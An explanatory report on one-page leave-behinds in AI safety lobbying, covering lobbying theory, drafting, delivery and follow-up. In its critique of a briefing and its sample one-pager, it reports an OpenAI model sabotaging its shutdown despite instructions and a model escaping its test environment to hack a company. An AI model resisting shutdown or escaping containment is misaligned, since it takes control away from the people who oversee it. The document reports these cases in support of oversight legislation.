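# One-page briefs and leave-behind documents in AI policy advocacy

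## What a leave-behind is and how AI safety advocates came to use it

A leave-behind is a document that an advocate leaves with a legislative office at or after a meeting. These meetings often last only fifteen to thirty minutes, and the person the advocate meets may have several more that day. The document gives the office a record of the advocate's argument, request and contact details. Professional lobbyists, trade associations, charities and volunteers use leave-behinds, and since 2023 people who lobby on the risks of advanced AI have used them too.

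The *Meet with Lawmakers Toolkit* from the American Geophysical Union (AGU), a society of earth and space scientists, uses "leave behind" and "one-pager" interchangeably for a summary of the key points, with contact information, that is clear enough for someone new to the topic. It is more useful to distinguish the terms. A one-pager is a leave-behind that fits on one side of a sheet and states the problem, the request and whom to contact. Lobbyists call the request the "ask", meaning a specific action by the legislator, such as co-sponsoring a named bill. Other leave-behinds run to several pages, and some, such as newspaper articles, are not the advocate's own work.

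Advocates also write policy memos and draft bill text, which serve different purposes. A policy memo makes the case for one recommendation, typically in one to three pages, and advocates often send it to the office before the meeting. Draft bill text is a proposal already written as legislation, which an office can edit and introduce. In practice, the documents differ in how much work they leave for the office. A one-pager summarizes what the advocate wants for a busy reader, a memo gives the reasons at greater length, and draft bill text covers some of the drafting the office would otherwise do.

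### Who reads it

In the US Congress, the first reader of a leave-behind is usually a staffer in the legislator's office. The American Historical Association's short primer *Congressional Meetings 101* prepares visitors to meet a staffer rather than the legislator, possibly in a busy reception area or a hallway.

Most congressional offices have a similar hierarchy, which the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Connect Resource Manual* (2012) describes for health-care grantees visiting Washington. The chief of staff oversees the office, reports directly to the member and often assesses the likely political reaction to a proposal. The legislative director ranks next, managing the policy staff and making recommendations on particular bills. Legislative assistants do most of the policy work, each covering a set of subjects. Legislative correspondents answer constituents' letters, support the assistants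 and sometimes replace them in meetings when schedules clash. The foundation told grantees that the legislative assistant would probably be their main contact, and that this relationship mattered as much as the one with the member.

A page that an advocate hands to a legislative assistant may have to make sense to a legislative director, a chief of staff and finally the member, none of whom heard the conversation.

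British parliamentarians have much smaller teams. According to García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, members of the House of Commons usually have three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures usually have two to four. Members of the House of Lords often have fewer, and some have no dedicated staff. García Martínez works for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against developing superintelligence, meaning AI systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined.

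The smaller teams also affect who attends the meeting. A follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026), counts 140 introductory briefings, 126 given directly to parliamentarians and 14 to staffers alone. A British leave-behind therefore often goes straight to the person who decides. Staffers have less need of it to relay the case, though the parliamentarian may still need it as a reminder weeks later.

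### Why lobbyists supply paper

In the early 1960s, Bauer, Pool and Dexter found that business lobbyists spent most of their effort on legislators who already agreed with them, and worked as "service bureaus" for those legislators' offices. Political scientists have long had trouble reconciling such behavior with the idea that lobbyists hand over documents to change minds, because lobbying allies would then seem to waste time.

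Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, offered an explanation of lobbying that fits the one-pager fairly well. They assume that legislators must work to influence policy, by writing bills, proposing amendments or building coalitions. Legislators care about many issues, some more than others, but are short of time, staff and information. Lobbyists specialise in a few issues and have hours to spend on them. A lobbyist can therefore help a sympathetic legislator by providing things the office would otherwise have to produce itself: policy analysis, political intelligence (such as who is likely to vote which way) and labour. One senator whom Matthews quoted in 1960 said that half an hour with a lobbyist saved hours of reading.

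The formal model comes from consumer theory. A legislator divides limited effort between progress on the lobbyist's issue and progress on everything else. The budget line shows the combinations the office can achieve, and the legislator chooses the one they prefer. In the subsidy theory, the lobbyist moves the budget line and does not try to change the legislator's preferences through persuasion.

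The line can move in two ways, and the difference matters for anyone writing a leave-behind. If a lobbyist supplies material for a speech the legislator had already decided to give, the help is a simple grant. It saves the office some hours, but the office may spend most of them on its other priorities. If the lobbyist brings an idea for an amendment, and the legislator tells an assistant to drop other work and develop it with the lobbyist, the help works like a matching grant. It grows with the effort the office puts in, and more of the combined effort goes to the lobbyist's issue. Hall and Deardorff write that lobbyists "do much more than make 'info-drops,'" and they think the matching grant is the more realistic picture.

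A one-pager that nobody follows up on is an info-drop in this sense. Hall and Deardorff did not study printed handouts, but one can infer from their theory that a one-pager should help most in an office that already leans the advocate's way and lacks the time to act, and more so if it leads to joint work. It should do little in an office that does not care about the issue. The theory predicts that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies, ignore opponents and seldom approach the uncommitted. It also explains why groups with no money for campaigns still get meetings, since they can supply research.

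Accounts of how lobbying works differ. One holds that interest groups trade campaign contributions for votes, but the evidence is mixed and the apparent prices are odd. A careful study of farm bills implied that farm groups could win a vote with an extra $180 in 1985 and $130 in 1990. Another account treats lobbyists as sources of information about what voters want or what a policy would do. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists can sometimes persuade legislators, but think the conditions for it are relatively uncommon.

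### The practice in lobbying and fly-in training

Nobody appears to have documented who first used "leave-behind" or "one-pager" for a lobbying paper. The studies from the 1960s show that the practice of giving legislators such papers is older than the surviving training guides. By 2012 the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation was telling its grantees that most congressional staff would expect a one-page document, which it called "the be-all, end-all of leave-behind materials". The foundation had by then helped people prepare for more than 1,500 meetings with policymakers.

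The foundation's manual includes three sample one-pagers. One of them, on a programme to prevent childhood obesity in schools, mentions "the end of 2008" as a future date, so it was written in about 2008. It opens with the national problem, describes the programme, gives the example of a middle school in Burlington, Iowa, that replaced fried food with baked, and lists contact details for both the school and the programme. It contains no request to the legislator. As a private foundation, the foundation could not lobby, so it barred participants from discussing specific bills at these meetings. They asked instead for things like a visit to a clinic or a letter supporting a grant application. The one-pager served mainly to introduce an organisation.

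The foundation also suggested leaving items such as business cards, a letter inviting the member to visit and a directly relevant news article. It discouraged long reports, glossy brochures and DVDs.

Where the law lets an organisation lobby, its leave-behind usually accompanies a legislative request. The American Historical Association primer includes a model question for visitors, with blanks for the number and name of a bill they want the member to co-sponsor, and an instruction to hand the staffer a one-page leave-behind at the end. Much of this training is for fly-ins, days when an association brings its supporters, most of them amateurs on a tight timetable, to the capital. If a fifteen-minute meeting is cut to ten, the School Nutrition Association's *LAC26 Meeting Planning Guide* (2026) allows members to explain the ask in one minute instead of two, provided the leave-behind is "clear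 and succinct".

A leave-behind also lets the organisers control the message. *Lawmaker Meeting*, a sheet of dos and don'ts for a 2026 lobby day run by ACS CAN, the American Cancer Society's advocacy arm, tells volunteers to leave a one-pager but forbids them to leave anything from outside the official packet. Groups differ on details such as when to hand it over. The *Lobby Visit Roadmap* (2024) from the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying group, tells volunteers to do so during the introductions rather than at the end.

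### How AI safety advocates took it up

People worried about AI came to this tradition late, and some learned it by trial and error. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue by Orpheus and hath, gives an early account. In it, Akash Wasil, under the name Orpheus, answers questions about his meetings in Washington. In the spring of 2023 Wasil was working on projects at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy organisation. One was a response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that had asked for comments on AI accountability. He wanted to know how policymakers would react to the ideas in it, so he emailed congressional offices, mostly without an introduction, and held about 50 to 70 meetings with staffers in May and June.

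Most of the staffers were legislative assistants or legislative correspondents, with a few legislative directors. They struck him as open-minded but short of time, with perhaps a hundred other priorities, and they had many basic questions, such as what a large language model is.

About halfway through, Wasil began to carry a printed one-pager that explained what CAIS was and summarised the regulatory ideas in the NTIA response. He later wished he had brought it from the start, and that the response, which ran to more than twenty pages, had been much shorter. As he describes it, the sheet mainly introduced CAIS, so it was closer to the health foundation's samples than to a page built around a bill.

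Many staffers wanted more than a summary and asked Wasil whether he had draft legislation, often for the licensing system he was proposing. He concluded that bringing a short version of a proposal written as a bill makes people take an advocate more seriously. This fits the subsidy theory, since drafting is work that an office would otherwise have to do. His judgment of the trip also fits the theory, because he thought most of its value probably lay in finding sympathetic staffers. Roughly four of these staffers both cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help move a bill. About a tenth of the offices were considering introducing legislation or taking a central part in someone else's.

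Wasil changed his emphasis in a later review of the dialogue, writing that advocates now gained less from telling officials that AI mattered for national security, because officials had largely accepted it. He wanted clear explanations of specific dangers, especially AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend, along with draft legislative language and memos making specific requests to particular agencies. He does not mention one-pagers there, but the advice is still relevant to them, because an introductory sheet is much less useful once the reader knows the subject.

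ControlAI's published guidance puts less weight on the handout. Neither of García Martínez's two long posts sets a one-page limit or any other length for leave-behinds, but they do describe using paper documents. In the first, García Martínez recommends showing parliamentarians the list of people who signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Advocates who simply assert the risk have to prove it on the spot, with little authority of their own. With the list, they can point to signatories such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of leading AI companies. Some parliamentarians also remark on seeing Bill Gates's name.

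García Martínez also brings recent press articles, partly as evidence that the public is interested. More often than not, the parliamentarian asks, "Can I keep them?" The clippings then become leave-behinds, which suggests that people want something to take away. The 2026 post quotes an advocate writing as Mass_Driver, who describes a similar request in the United States. In April 2025, the director of a congressional district office asked for materials that would help explain what a data center is.

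Other ControlAI material gives more detail on policy content but not on document format. *How to Help* advises organisations to offer officials ControlAI's policy brief for their country and to put interested officials in touch with the group about concrete legislation. Alongside its *Campaign Statement*, ControlAI reports that it prepared a full draft bill with the help of parliamentary lawyers and presented it to No. 10, the prime minister's office. It invites parliamentarians to introduce the bill. ControlAI's collection of supporter guides covers letters to lawmakers and conversations with friends but lists nothing on meeting handouts.

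American volunteers have filled that gap in their own ways. *Congressional Briefing Printouts* (Torres, 2026) includes a four-page leave-behind for congressional offices, made with resources from ControlAI and the campaign group PauseAI. It covers who is raising the alarm, how fast AI is advancing, documented cases of worrying behaviour by AI systems, and a policy framework. The only single sheet in the set, the *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, is meant only for the advocate. It repeats the advice to show the signatory list and credits its lessons to "140+ congressional briefings". Those briefings were García Martínez's meetings with British parliamentarians, so some of the advice now circulating in Washington is based on experience with a different legislature, where the politician usually attends the meeting.

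The founder of the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, a small alliance of local organisations that began in February 2026, advises other local groups to leave a one-pager with a basic overview of the existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and to get the staffer's contact details. In a first meeting, the founder asked for work towards an international treaty and for a non-binding resolution supporting one, but the recommended page is an explainer. It is closer to Wasil's 2023 sheet than to the legislative language he later called for. This may be because the founder thinks a local group should mainly build a relationship with the office, show that constituents care and keep staff up to date, while policy experts work out the details of a treaty.

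## Writing the page

### The ask

The ask comes first because it determines which facts belong on the page. According to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation manual, a good ask is within the policymaker's power, linked to an issue the policymaker cares about, and useful to the advocate's work.

A policymaker's power to act on a request depends on their office and committee seats. A member of the House of Representatives can cosponsor a House bill, sign a letter, question a witness or request a briefing, but cannot vote on treaties, which go to the Senate, or give orders to the Department of Defense. Committee seats add options. For example, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal for a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI, went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. An advocate could ask a senator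 on that committee to press for a hearing, and ask other senators to cosponsor. PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide* lists six committees to look for in a legislator's biography, including Senate Commerce and the homeland security committees of both chambers.

The model request in PauseAI's guide is for the office to cosponsor or support a named bill. If there is no bill, the guide suggests asking the member to make AI safety a priority and talk to colleagues. This is a weak substitute because a month later neither the advocate nor the staffer could tell whether the member had done it. Asking the member to write to a named agency would be easier to check.

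When advocates support several bills, it is better to print a separate page for each and bring the one that suits the office. For example, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, announced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, which would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow or shut them down. On the same day, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, announced a broader framework for regulating advanced AI. A page that requests support for both gives the staffer two bills to research and no indication of which matters more.

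### From the opening line to the date

The opening line should contain the ask and the main reason for it. Writers of policy memos call this "bottom line up front". A staffer who reads only that sentence will still know what the advocate wants.

The problem comes next, in plain words. People who work in AI safety use a lot of jargon without noticing it. A "sandbox", for example, is a sealed-off test environment, and most readers will understand the longer phrase at once. A 300-word brief has room for perhaps one new term.

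Two or three facts are enough, and each needs a source and a date. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation gives two model facts about people aged 75 or older in one state: 30 percent have difficulty with stairs and 40 percent cannot walk half a mile. A staffer could repeat those to a legislator in a corridor. The *Meeting Cheat Sheet* includes the line that AI's creators understand "~3%" of it, but gives no source and no indication of what the 3% measures, so a staffer who repeated it couldn't answer a follow-up question.

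The page should also connect the ask to the district or the legislator's record. AGU suggests starting with effects on the state or district and with the member's values, such as national security or a strong economy. PauseAI similarly links labour priorities to job losses and security priorities to malicious use. The *Meeting Cheat Sheet* warns against changing the message for each audience, but a brief can follow both pieces of advice by keeping the ask and the factual claims the same and changing only the local example.

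The writer has to guess which objection this office is most likely to raise to this ask. The *Meeting Cheat Sheet* answers eleven common objections, but most concern AI risk in general, so those answers are more useful in conversation than on a page about a bill. Some are also too confident. Its suggested reply to "Experts disagree" is that experts put the risk somewhere between 10% and 50%, so "even the floor is 10%". Some prominent AI researchers, including Yann LeCun, put it far lower, and a well-read staffer may know that, so a short answer that admits a real limit is safer.

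The page ends with contact details and the date. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation advises naming a contact who is easy to reach, who may not be the person who attended the meeting. It also advises dating the page because staff may return to it months later.

The word budget below is this report's illustration, not a published standard. It leaves room on one side of a sheet for a logo, headings and some white space.

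| Part of the page | Words |
|---|---|
| Opening line, with the ask | 35 |
| The problem in plain words | 70 |
| Two or three sourced facts | 90 |
| Link to the district or the legislator's interests | 40 |
| Strongest objection and a short answer | 45 |
| Contact details and date | 20 |
| Total | 300 |

### One page, two or four

Advisers disagree about length. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation favors one page, arguing that offices are "inundated with information" and have no time to look through papers. It suggests that advocates leave the highlights and let staff come back with questions. A single page also forces the writer to choose what to include, which is probably the better argument for it.

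PauseAI recommends "two-pagers" that summarise a bill, the group's priorities or both, and says they are common practice among lobbying groups. Two pages fit on one sheet of paper, and the second side can hold a summary of the bill, but writers risk filling it with a second ask. A policy memo is one to three pages long because it must explain the background and answer counterarguments, and it suits a reader who has already agreed to consider the proposal.

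The four pages that Torres uses have some merit, because a claim that AI could cause human extinction invites more scepticism than a claim about school lunches, and the extra length leaves room for evidence. But it only helps if the reader finds the request, and a staffer may never turn to page four.

None of these advisers reports testing one length against another. A sensible compromise is to leave one page and keep the longer document ready for anyone who asks for the evidence.

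### What offices and groups publish on AI bills

Advocates rarely publish one-pagers on AI bills, perhaps because they hand them over in person. The closest published documents are press releases, bill summaries and call scripts, each of which serves some of the same purposes.

In one sentence, the text on New York's RAISE Act from the Office of State Senator Andrew Gounardes names the bill, says that it creates safety standards and incident reporting for the most powerful AI models, and answers the most likely objection by adding that it does so "without stifling innovation". The answer is only an assertion, but a reader can repeat it. The document also links to its evidence, including a newspaper article, company reports and the bill itself. Its named contact is the senator's communications director, so it was evidently written for journalists. A version for legislators would need to make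 a specific request and name a policy contact.

Lieu's press release on the AI Kill Switch Act is much longer than a page and includes endorsements from five organisations. The most useful part for someone writing a one-page brief is a three-bullet list that covers the shutdown requirement, the government's graduated emergency powers and incident reporting in under 70 words. MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly summarises the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in one sentence, but a general reader may need its terms "loss-of-control risks" and "DOE" explained.

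The clearest ask is in 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a telephone script of about 70 words that ControlAI contributed. The caller asks the office to cosponsor H.R. 9917 and gives one reason. The script includes no evidence, so it would make a thin leave-behind. Its template also has a slot for either a representative or a senator, although a senator cannot cosponsor a House bill.

### Cutting a four-page briefing to one

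Torres's *AI Safety Briefing* (2026) has almost everything these documents lack, but it has far too much material. It is roughly 1,740 words long, excluding footers. It makes more than forty factual claims that a staffer could check, including four poll results, six incidents of AI misbehaviour and a table showing the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Its three numbered next steps contain four asks, because the first combines two. It also lists three things the government should prohibit.

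The opening box is labeled "Bottom line" and has 86 words on the danger. It ends with a call for Congress to act now, with no explanation of how. The first numbered request comes about 1,500 words later, on the last page. That page also has most of the unexplained jargon, such as "dual-use" and "IAEA-like body".

#### Checking the figures

The briefing's poll numbers are mostly accurate, but its descriptions of them are looser. It reports that 97% of Americans agree AI should be subject to safety rules, and Vigers and Lall give the same figure from a Gallup survey in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. But only 54% of respondents said the government should write rules for AI companies, and 53% said companies should work together on shared rules. The 97% figure therefore shows that almost everyone wants some rules for AI, but it is little evidence of support for the prohibition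 that the briefing requests.

The 80% who support safety rules even if that means slower development also come from that survey. Support was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents, so the briefing's heading about agreement across party lines is fair. But Gallup asked about maintaining rules for "AI safety and data security" without asking which rules people had in mind.

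The briefing gives a third figure, 73%, for public support of mandatory government approval before deployment. According to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, respondents chose a package that combined safety and security measures with approval by a government board, so some of them may have wanted only the safety and security measures.

The claim that 64% of people oppose developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe matches a survey of 2,000 adults by the Future of Life Institute (2025). The institute also runs the petition for prohibition that the briefing cites, so a sceptical office might discount the result.

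The briefing's most serious error is about shutdown. It states that OpenAI's most capable model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risk, "even when explicitly told to allow shutdown". TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* reports that the model, o3, did this in 7 of 100 runs with that instruction.

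A staffer can spot some inconsistencies without checking an outside source, and noticing even one will make them wonder about the rest of the document. The first page attributes the estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe to Anthropic's chief executive, but the last page attributes it to "the CEOs building these systems". Likewise, one page describes the system that escaped its test environment as Anthropic's "newest AI", while another describes it as "an earlier version" of the company's most capable AI.

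#### What has dated since April

The briefing describes the escape from the test environment as happening "this month", which was out of date by May. Its table of AI progress stops at Claude Opus 4.6, but by July Lieu's office was writing about the newer Mythos 5 and Fable 5. OpenAI had also released models stronger than o3, a 2025 model, before the briefing appeared.

The claim of "zero federal safety requirements" now needs more care. An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office describes a 2 June 2026 executive order that asked companies to let the government assess their models' cyber capabilities before release. Participation is voluntary, so the order created no requirement. But Lieu's office also reports that the Department of Commerce used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models. Staff who know about these events may think "zero" is wrong, or at least that the advocate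 has not kept up.

There is also a newer public opinion survey, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which polled 1,007 likely voters in June. It found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Asked to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's, respondents preferred standards by 66% to 21%. A staffer could fairly raise that result against a page that requests prohibition. It does not strictly contradict the 64% in the earlier survey, since a ban until systems are proven safe differs from an unconditional ban.

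#### What to cut

The asks come first. A single member of Congress can request a classified briefing on AI risks, and an advocate who will accept nothing short of prohibition could build a page around that request. A single office cannot direct the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, and the president would have to negotiate a treaty. The page below replaces all four requests with cosponsorship of the AI Kill Switch Act, which did not exist in April. This is a smaller request than Torres makes, but ControlAI, which also wants superintelligence prohibited, supports the bill as a step in the right direction.

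Most of the other cuts follow from that ask. The signatory list and the quotations from company leaders are more useful in conversation, so the advocate can bring them on a separate sheet. The page on growing capabilities can go, because the case for an off switch does not depend on how fast AI is improving, and those figures go out of date fastest. Of the six incidents, only the shutdown test stays, with the corrected number, because the others do not bear directly on the bill. The newspaper headlines can go too, since they add no evidence. One sentence replaces the table that compares AI with dog food and aircraft. The arguments about agencies and treaties belong in a memo on those proposals. One poll on the off switch replaces four about regulation in general.

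About 250 words remain. The italics mark what the advocate has to fill in:

> **Cosponsor the AI Kill Switch Act**
>
> Please cosponsor H.R. 9917, the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems.
>
> AI systems now carry out tasks on their own, such as writing software and operating computers, and their developers cannot fully predict what they will do. If a system breaks into another company's network or starts causing serious harm, someone has to be able to stop it. No federal law requires the developer to have a working way to do so.
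>
> - In tests by Palisade Research in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, although the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown.
> - Rep. Lieu's office reported in July 2026 that an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
> - In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems.
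>
> A system that breaks into one company's network could do the same to *a hospital or utility in the district*. The bill also fits the Representative's work on *a committee or earlier bill*.
>
> The bill does not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But the most capable American systems run on computers their developers control, and there a shutdown order can work.
>
> *Name*, constituent from *town*. *Phone, email*. Checked December 2026.

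The second fact is the weakest because it comes from a sponsor of the bill. Before printing, the advocate should replace that source with an account from one of the two companies. H.R. 9917 will also lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it becomes law first. A page for the new Congress would need to cite the number of a reintroduced bill or ask the member to help reintroduce the bill.

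## Delivering the page and following up

### When to hand it over

An advocate can send the page with the meeting request, bring it out during the meeting or leave it at the end.

The best document to send before a meeting is a policy memo. Offices receive many meeting requests, and a clear memo shows the staffer that the visitor has prepared and wants something specific. If the staffer reads it, the two can spend the meeting on questions and next steps instead of background. But a busy legislative assistant may never open the attachment, so the advocate should still be ready to make the case from the beginning.

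Handing the page over early, as the Quaker lobbying group does, lets the advocate point to the bill number and the staffer write notes on the sheet. This suits material that people can take in at a glance, such as ControlAI's list of signatories. A dense page is riskier because the staffer may read it instead of listening.

The American Historical Association primer puts the handover at the end of the meeting, along with the thanks. This keeps attention on the conversation, but meetings often end in a hurry, and a visitor may forget the page if the staffer is called away. A good time to hand over a one-pager is probably during the ask, because the staffer has already heard the case and the request on the page matches the one they are hearing.

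### Paper, email and the absent legislator

In late 2014, Associations Now's *Heading to the Hill?* reported on a survey of more than 450 legislative staff by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that works with congressional offices. Of those surveyed, 94 percent said it was helpful for visitors to leave a one-to-two-page summary, and 86 percent said the same of a follow-up email with attached material. Staff could approve of both, so the gap is a weak reason to prefer paper, and the survey is also twelve years old.

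An advocate who leaves a printed sheet and emails the same page that day gets the advantages of both formats. The advocate can hand over the sheet in a hallway without needing an email address. Staff can search for the email months later, forward it to a colleague and open its links.

When the legislator is absent, the visitor should give the page to the legislative assistant who covers the subject. If the assistant is busy, the visitor can ask the front desk for the assistant's name and email address. PauseAI points out that district offices mostly help constituents with their problems, while Washington offices handle policy. A visitor who leaves a page at a district office should therefore also email it to the policy staffer in Washington.

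### Staff who summarise documents with AI

House and Senate staff may use chatbots to summarise documents, within limits. The Committee on House Administration's *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy* (2024) announced a House-wide AI policy that September. The House also banned staff from using Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, that year, but Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reported that the House was introducing it. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that House staff can now use Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They may not enter sensitive material, such as information about constituents, or let a chatbot finalise legislation.

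In March 2026 the Senate approved Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT for work with Senate data. The approval memo, which 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use* reproduces in full, lists "summarizing information" among the routine tasks for Copilot. Copilot cannot search a staffer's email or shared folders on its own, so it will summarise an emailed page only if someone puts the page into a prompt. In September, *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that Senate offices still could not use more advanced tools.

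Congressional offices differ in how they use AI. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff, said in an interview for *Can Congress Use AI?* (Tews, 2026) that some members had banned AI in their offices and that many staffers had never written a prompt. Most of the staff who spoke to The Washington Post did not know the rules, and FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* notes that neither chamber publishes its AI policy.

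Under these rules, House staff are not allowed to give a chatbot information such as a constituent's name, phone number or email address. The POPVOX Foundation's *Generative AI Use Policy*, a template that offices can adapt, also bars private email correspondence but recommends AI for summarising public documents. An advocate who emails a page can make it easier for staff to use a chatbot by posting the page online without personal details and linking to it, while keeping the contact details in the email and on the printed copy. It is unknown how often staff run leave-behinds through a chatbot, and a 300-word page hardly needs it, though a longer memo might.

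### PauseCon 2026

PauseAI US prepared mostly amateur lobbyists to meet congressional staffers at PauseCon 2026, a conference it held in Washington. The group wants an international treaty to halt development of the most advanced AI. Its organising director, Felix De Simone, scheduled meetings for at least sixty people and made binders of material. The volunteers, some from as far away as Idaho and Alaska, first attended a lobbying workshop.

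Volunteers also visited offices that had no meeting slot, to leave material and get contact details for a follow-up. Nobody was available when a group from New Jersey visited Senator Cory Booker's office, but they left with a contact. On a visit like that, the contact is probably more useful than the paper, because a sheet left on the front desk may never reach the right person, whereas the advocate can email a named staffer and ask for a meeting.

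A confirmed meeting with a legislator can also become a meeting with staff. De Simone and another volunteer expected to meet Representative Veronica Escobar of Texas, but a vote delayed her and she only had time to say hello, so they made their case to her staff.

The organisers told all volunteers to ask first for support for the treaty and a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act was the more moderate option. Volunteers would also ask members of the foreign affairs committees for a hearing on extinction risk and a possible treaty, and members of the commerce committees for a hearing on extinction risk and domestic regulation. They would ask senators on the Commerce Committee to push for a floor vote on the Act, which had stalled there.

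That is too much for one page, so organisers could print a version for each committee. They should also check which party controls each committee. One New Jersey volunteer found the committee asks of little use because all the members on their list were Democrats, who had little influence over Republican-run committees.

A volunteer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, showed De Simone a graphic of bipartisan statements on the subject, but it came too late for the binders. De Simone wished it had been available earlier, and they printed a copy. Fly-in organisers could avoid such delays by asking allied groups for their best material before printing. Anything that still arrives late can go in the follow-up email.

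### Following up

Staffers rarely commit to anything in the meeting. PauseAI warns volunteers to expect an answer like "I can't speak for the Congressman", with a promise to get back to them. Its follow-up schedule has three steps:

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Immediately after the meeting | Email thanks, repeat the ask and say that you will be in touch |
| Two weeks later | Repeat the ask, add any new information and ask whether the legislator has decided |
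| Four or more weeks later | Arrange another meeting if there is a reason for one, such as progress on the bill |

The American Historical Association primer tells visitors to send the first email within 24 hours and include a copy of the leave-behind. It also tells them to answer promptly any question they promised to look into. Such an answer gives the advocate a better reason to write than a reminder does.

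The legislative calendar may require changes to the follow-up schedule. PauseAI advises meeting at least one to two weeks before a vote, which leaves little time for a second meeting. An advocate who meets an office in mid-December 2026 would reach the third step after the new Congress begins, when the bill number on the original page will probably be out of date.

The Congressional Management Foundation report, as quoted in Associations Now, warns advocates against becoming a "pen pal", the staff's name for someone who writes too often. However, a local organiser at PauseCon described contacting a representative's office for weeks until it came on board. This one success does not show that persistence usually works or that follow-up changes votes. Staff have less reason to resent a message that contains something new, such as a source they asked for or an amendment to the bill.

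### What to have ready if the office is interested

The advocate should be able to send the sources the same day. A list with a link for every figure on the page is enough, and making it before the meeting also catches mistakes.

A staffer who wants the full argument needs the policy memo. It should open with the same ask as the one-pager, followed by a summary of three to five sentences. Supporting documents belong in an appendix to keep the memo short.

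Draft bill text is harder to get right. The staffers who asked Wasil for it in 2023 presumably hoped it would save them work, but it can create work for the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into bills. The office's head, Warren Burke, testified in March 2026 that text from outside groups often takes significantly longer to review and revise, whether a person or a computer wrote it. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* also cites a Politico interview in which someone who has advised the office said that fixing AI-drafted bills takes longer than writing them from scratch. Even a small error, such as defining "state" as only the fifty states, can exclude Washington, DC, and tribal nations from a federal programme.

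An advocate who offers bill text should have someone with drafting experience check it, especially the definitions and references to existing law. It also helps to attach a plain outline of who would have to do what, and what happens if they don't. The lawyers can then draft from the outline if the bill text is unusable.

### When a page counts as lobbying

The wording of a page can determine whether a US charity must count it as lobbying. Alliance for Justice's *What is Lobbying Under the 501(h) Election?* (2018) explains that public charities can choose between two tests. One requires lobbying to be an insubstantial part of the charity's activities, but does not clearly define lobbying. The other, the 501(h) election, measures what the charity spends on lobbying and defines the term in detail. A charity that chooses this test may lobby up to a spending limit without losing its tax exemption,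 according to an explanation of the rules in Tax Notes. It must count the cost of any page that qualifies as lobbying toward that limit.

The federal regulation *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, available in the eCFR, defines direct lobbying as "any attempt to influence any legislation through communication with" a legislator or an employee of a legislative body. Communication with other officials who may help formulate the legislation also counts if its main purpose is to influence legislation. In either case, the communication must refer to specific legislation and reflect a view on it.

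These two sentences fall on either side of the line:

> Please cosponsor H.R. 9917, which would require AI developers to keep a working off switch.

> AI systems now carry out tasks on their own, and their developers cannot fully predict what they will do.

The first names a bill and supports it, so it is direct lobbying. The second only describes a problem. It resembles an example in the regulation where an organisation gives a legislator a paper on a state's environmental problems that takes no view on any bill or specific proposal. Removing the bill number from the first sentence would not change the result, because "specific legislation" includes proposals that nobody has introduced yet. If the charity's representative hands over a neutral page but asks aloud for a cosponsor, that request is still lobbying.

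There are four main exceptions:

- Nonpartisan analysis may reach a conclusion about a bill, but it must present the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. The charity also cannot distribute it only to people interested in one side. A careful memo might qualify, but a one-pager that argues for a bill probably would not.
- Discussion of broad social or economic problems is exempt if it does not address the merits of a specific proposal or directly urge people to act on legislation.
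- Technical advice is exempt when a legislative body or committee requests it in writing. A request from one member's staffer does not count.
- A charity may defend its own existence, powers or tax status.

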